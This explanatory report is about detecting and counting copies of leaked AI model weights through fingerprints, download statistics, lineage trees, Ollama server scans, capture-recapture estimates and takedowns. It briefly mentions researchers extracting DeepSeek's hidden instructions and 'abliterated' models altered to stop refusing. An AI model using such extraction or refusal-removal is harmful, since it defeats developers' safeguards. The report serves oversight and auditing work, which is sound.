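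In an April 2026 memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote that the developers couldn't replicate the American models' full capabilities but could sell similar models at a lower price, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A model run from stolen weights would have all the original's capabilities.

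Distillation can also complicate test results. Zhu and colleagues' tests should find a distilled model independent, because its hidden units didn't come from the original. Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether a model is independent of the original's whole training run, and a distilled model isn't, because it was trained on text the original generated. Their experiments with text alone show that such text carries a faint trace of the order of the original's training data. A distilled model might conceivably inherit some of that trace, so a very small p-value from the query test is strong evidence of a connection but doesn't entirely rule out distillation.

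| Finding | If someone copied the weights | If someone distilled the model | If both trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hidden units | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |
| Trace of the training order | Expected | Conceivable, probably faint | Not expected |
| Answer to a secret random question | Likely, if the mark has survived | Unlikely | Practically impossible |
| Similar answers | Expected | Expected | Common |
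| Another model's name | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Similar answers and mistaken names

Similar answers are weak evidence of copying even without distillation, because developers train on much of the same public text. Zhu and colleagues measured how far the next-word probabilities of several models differed from those of Llama 2. Code Llama, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 2, differed more from it than the original Llama and Amber did, though both were trained independently of Llama 2. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own derivatives. An auditor who relied on similar answers could accuse an innocent developer or miss a real copy.

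A model that identifies itself as another model has usually learned the name from text. Transcripts of conversations with well-known chatbots are widespread online, and a developer may train on them without noticing. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wallarm extracted the hidden instructions from DeepSeek's model. According to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*, they thought the instructions suggested that the model "may have received transferred knowledge from OpenAI models". Even if they were right, this would suggest that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, not that it had their weights.

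A suspect model's use of the original's name is only weak evidence that it is a copy. Suppose that one in 1,000 suspect models is a copy, that every copy outputs the original's name as its own, and that 5% of the others do too. Of 1,000 suspects, about 51 would output the name and only one would be a copy, so the chance that such a model is a copy is 2%. If a test that detects 85% of copies with a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁸ flagged a suspect instead, the chance would be above 99.99%.

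## Estimating how many copies are outside control

A fingerprint can confirm that a particular file is a copy, but it doesn't tell an auditor how many others exist. Four different numbers could answer that question, and people often confuse them. Suppose that a company downloads an open model once, installs it on 200 servers, runs it on 50 of them and fine-tunes three new versions:

| Number | What it counts | At this company |
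|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests to a site that hosts the model | 1 |
| Stored copies | Files from which someone could run the model | 200 |
| Running copies | Copies loaded into memory, ready to answer | 50 |
| Modified descendants | Different versions made from the weights | 3 |

The number of downloads can also exceed the number of copies. Suppose a developer's test software requests the same model every day for a year from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. This adds 365 downloads but perhaps no lasting copy.

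### Downloads

According to *Models Download Stats*, Hugging Face counts a download whenever someone requests a particular file, usually a small settings file. It also counts requests for details about that file, so the total can rise without anyone receiving the weights. For GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, it counts every file, so someone who fetches a repository with ten compressed versions adds ten downloads.

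For datasets, Hugging Face counts all files sent to one internet address within five minutes as one download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. It makes no such correction for models. Publishers can pay for logs that let them count unique downloaders, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, but an outside auditor would need the publisher's cooperation to get them. The running totals may also be unreliable. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user reports that the all-time figures for several models fell from one day to the next.

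*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download per user per day. The counts still included many automatic downloads. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, downloads the small model OPT-125M as part of its own testing. To reduce this effect, the paper limits some of its results to downloads within a year of a model's creation, which also excludes deliberate downloads of older models. The data cover only models that were still public at the time of collection, so they would omit a leaked model that Hugging Face had already removed.

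Other copies never appear in the count. Lambert and Brand (2026) note in *The ATOM Report* that a company can download a model once and then run a large service from its own storage. Cloud companies keep copies for their customers, and people also use other sites, such as ModelScope. Many users download a repackaged version instead of the original, and Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that convert models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. People who get a model through file sharing or from a colleague's disk leave no record on Hugging Face. A download count is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of copies.

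Download counts are also easy to fake. In May 2026 an attacker published a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text, and included software that steals data from Windows computers. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours (The Hacker News, 2026). The attacker is suspected of inflating these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. Counting one download per user per day would remove repeated requests from one account, but not requests spread over thousands of accounts. Someone could also inflate a leaked model's download count to make it look too widespread to be worth pursuing.

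### Modified descendants

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, using a tag in which the uploader can name the model's parent. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five of them fine-tuned and the rest compressed. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own.

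The trees are incomplete because the tag naming a model's parent is optional. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models have this tag. If only 30% of Granite's descendants had it, the true number of descendants would be nearly 500. But that probably overstates the gap, because some models without the tag have no parent.

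The count also depends on what researchers leave out. Lambert and Brand exclude descendants with five or fewer downloads, as well as re-uploads in formats for personal computers. These exclusions make sense for measuring a model's influence, but an auditor looking for copies needs the re-uploads because each is a working copy. Even with these filters, spam produced a false peak in June 2024.

Searching by name finds only descendants that uploaders label as such. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists over 8,000 models under "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests. Someone hiding a leaked model would presumably give it an innocent name and leave the parent tag empty.

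To find such a model, the auditor has to look at the weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model in about two minutes, instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes. Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 11 years on one connection, or 40 days on a hundred, though many models are smaller and would take less time.

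False matches are a bigger obstacle. The tool made none among 107 pairs in which one model didn't come from the other. With so few pairs, the true false-match rate could still be as high as 2.8% (at 95% confidence), or about 80,000 false matches across the site. Like REEF, the tool could therefore only narrow the search.

None of these methods can detect models on private machines, and Horwitz and colleagues think private repositories hold many more models than public ones. Missing models can also distort the trees. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that no intermediate model is missing. If someone fine-tuned a leaked model privately and published only later versions, the method could attach those versions to the wrong parent.

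### Running copies that scanners can reach

Two research groups have searched the internet for computers that run Ollama, a program for using language models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. If the owner changes a setting, or uses a common installation method that opens it to the network, anyone on the internet may be able to send it questions without a password. A scanner can try every address in IPv4, the older internet address system, and retrieve a list of models from each Ollama server it finds.

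In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a search it ran with Censys, a company that maps the internet. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned daily for a year, ending in February 2026.

| | SentinelLABS and Censys | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the search | 293 days | 362 days with data |
| Servers seen at least once | 175,108 | 152,137 |
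| Share seen only once | 36% | 26% |
| Servers seen repeatedly | A core of about 23,000 | About 15,700 on at least 90 days |
| Servers on an average day | Not reported | 13,254 |

The large totals are cumulative. On the last day of their study, Xu and colleagues found only 16,059 servers, about a tenth of their total for the year. Around 6% of the addresses changed from one day to the next, and half appeared on five days or fewer. Xu and colleagues counted internet addresses, so a home computer could appear as several servers if its provider kept changing its address.

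There are also more copies than servers. In Xu and colleagues' data, each server listed about four models on average, so the 16,059 servers would have held roughly 60,000 stored copies. Far fewer were running. SentinelLABS found a group of about 5,000 highly available servers, each running an average of 1.8 models at a time.

Both scans missed servers that were closed to the internet. Xu and colleagues list several other gaps, including servers behind firewalls or password checks, servers on the newer IPv6 part of the internet, and servers that don't use Ollama's standard port (the numbered channel on which a program listens). The scans also depend on the model names that servers report. Ollama lets users copy a model under a new name, so a leaked model could be listed under the name of an ordinary one.

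### Estimating what the scans missed

If two scans cover the same population, their overlap indicates how many servers both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a later catch.

Suppose that scan A finds 400 servers running a particular model and scan B finds 300, and that 60 appear in both. Scan A therefore found 20% of the servers in scan B. If it also found 20% of all servers, the total is 400 ÷ 0.2 = 2,000. Chapman's formula corrects a bias that arises when the overlap is small:

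estimated total = (400 + 1) × (300 + 1) ÷ (60 + 1) − 1 ≈ 1,980

Together the scans found 640 different servers, so they missed about 1,340 of the estimated 1,980. The standard error of the total is about 207, which gives a 95% range of roughly 1,570 to 2,380 servers.

The estimate includes only servers that the scans had some chance of finding. If another 3,000 servers sat behind firewalls, neither scan would find them, so the counts of 400, 300 and 60 would stay the same. The formula would still give 1,980, although the true total would be nearly 5,000. If the estimate is accurate for the copies that scanners can reach, it is therefore a lower bound on all running copies.

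It may be inaccurate even for those. If some servers are easier to find than others, both scans tend to find the same ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Turnover makes the estimate too high. If a quarter of the servers close and are replaced by new ones before scan B, the expected overlap falls from 60 to 45 and the formula gives 2,620, although there were never more than about 1,980 servers online at once. The turnover that Xu and colleagues measured is high enough that the two scans should take place on the same day.

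An outsider can't apply the formula to the two Ollama studies, because Xu and colleagues keep their list of addresses private to protect the servers' owners. The estimated total would depend heavily on how many addresses appeared in both lists. It would be about 190,000 if 140,000 addresses did, and about 266,000 if 100,000 did. Both figures would be totals for the whole period, and the turnover problem is worst for such totals.

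### Counting copies of a leaked closed model

When a closed model leaks, an auditor can collect several kinds of evidence, and each of them counts something different.

| Evidence | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File-sharing peers | Computers exchanging the file at the time | People who have finished and disconnected |
| Mirrors | Sites that offer the file | How many people downloaded it from each site |
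| Hosted services that answer like the model | Services that outsiders can query | Private use, and the number of copies behind each service |
| Available chips | The most copies that could run at once | Stored copies |

In a file-sharing network such as BitTorrent, people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, and all participants can see each other's IP addresses. An auditor could record the addresses in two independent samples and apply Chapman's formula. But someone who disconnects after finishing the download still has the copy, and their address is no longer visible. The network also identifies the file by its hash, so a compressed version has a separate group of peers that the auditor has to find.

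Adding the counts together would be wrong because one person might get the file through file sharing, put it on a mirror and run a public service with it. A service might also use a distilled model that gives similar answers, so the auditor would have to confirm that it uses the same weights before counting it.

Hardware limits only the number of running copies. A 1-terabyte model needs the memory of 13 H100s. The owner of 1,000 H100s could therefore run at most 76 copies at normal speed, or 142 if they compressed the weights to half that size. The practical limit is lower, because the chips also need memory for each conversation. A user willing to accept slower output could run more copies by keeping part of the model in ordinary memory.

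This limit is most useful for small groups. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China is 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 50,000 copies if all the chips were H100s. Each running copy can serve many users at once, so a limit on copies is a weaker limit on the number of users. Storing copies is easy, since a 20-terabyte disk can hold 20 of them and needs no AI chips.

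### What takedowns achieve

A takedown makes a model harder to find and slows the spread of new copies, but it doesn't delete existing copies. Hugging Face disabled the fake OpenAI repository, and researchers then found six more with similar malicious code. The auditor should save a leaked model's download figures and list of known descendants before asking a site to remove the model, since this evidence may disappear with the files.

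Takedowns work best where one company controls many servers. The ten largest cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of Xu and colleagues' observations, so even full cooperation from all ten would not have affected more than half of the exposed servers' activity. SentinelLABS notes that nobody has similar control over computers in people's homes. It could not assign 16% to 19% of the servers in its data to a type of network, depending on the classification. It concludes that no central authority could switch all these servers off.

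Many owners might also ignore a request to delete a model. Xu and colleagues followed servers running versions of Ollama with known security flaws. Depending on the flaw, between 0.4% and 2.9% had upgraded at the same address by the end of the study, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. This turnover makes a takedown's effect hard to measure, because many servers would have disappeared anyway. An auditor should compare the leaked model with a similar one that nobody tried to remove.

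Even a successful takedown may not last. Suppose a campaign removes 950 of 1,000 public copies. If each public copy then leads to one new copy a week, the total doubles weekly and returns to 1,000 in less than five weeks. The campaign has to continue for as long as people want the model, and somebody with an offline copy can upload it again at any time.

Repeated scans can make it unlikely that a copy remains in the places they cover. If each scan has an independent 20% chance of finding a given server, ten scans will miss it only 11% of the time. But no number of scans will find a copy on a disconnected disk. Capture-recapture doesn't solve this, because it estimates the total from what the scans find. If two scans both find nothing, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of zero, however many copies are offline.
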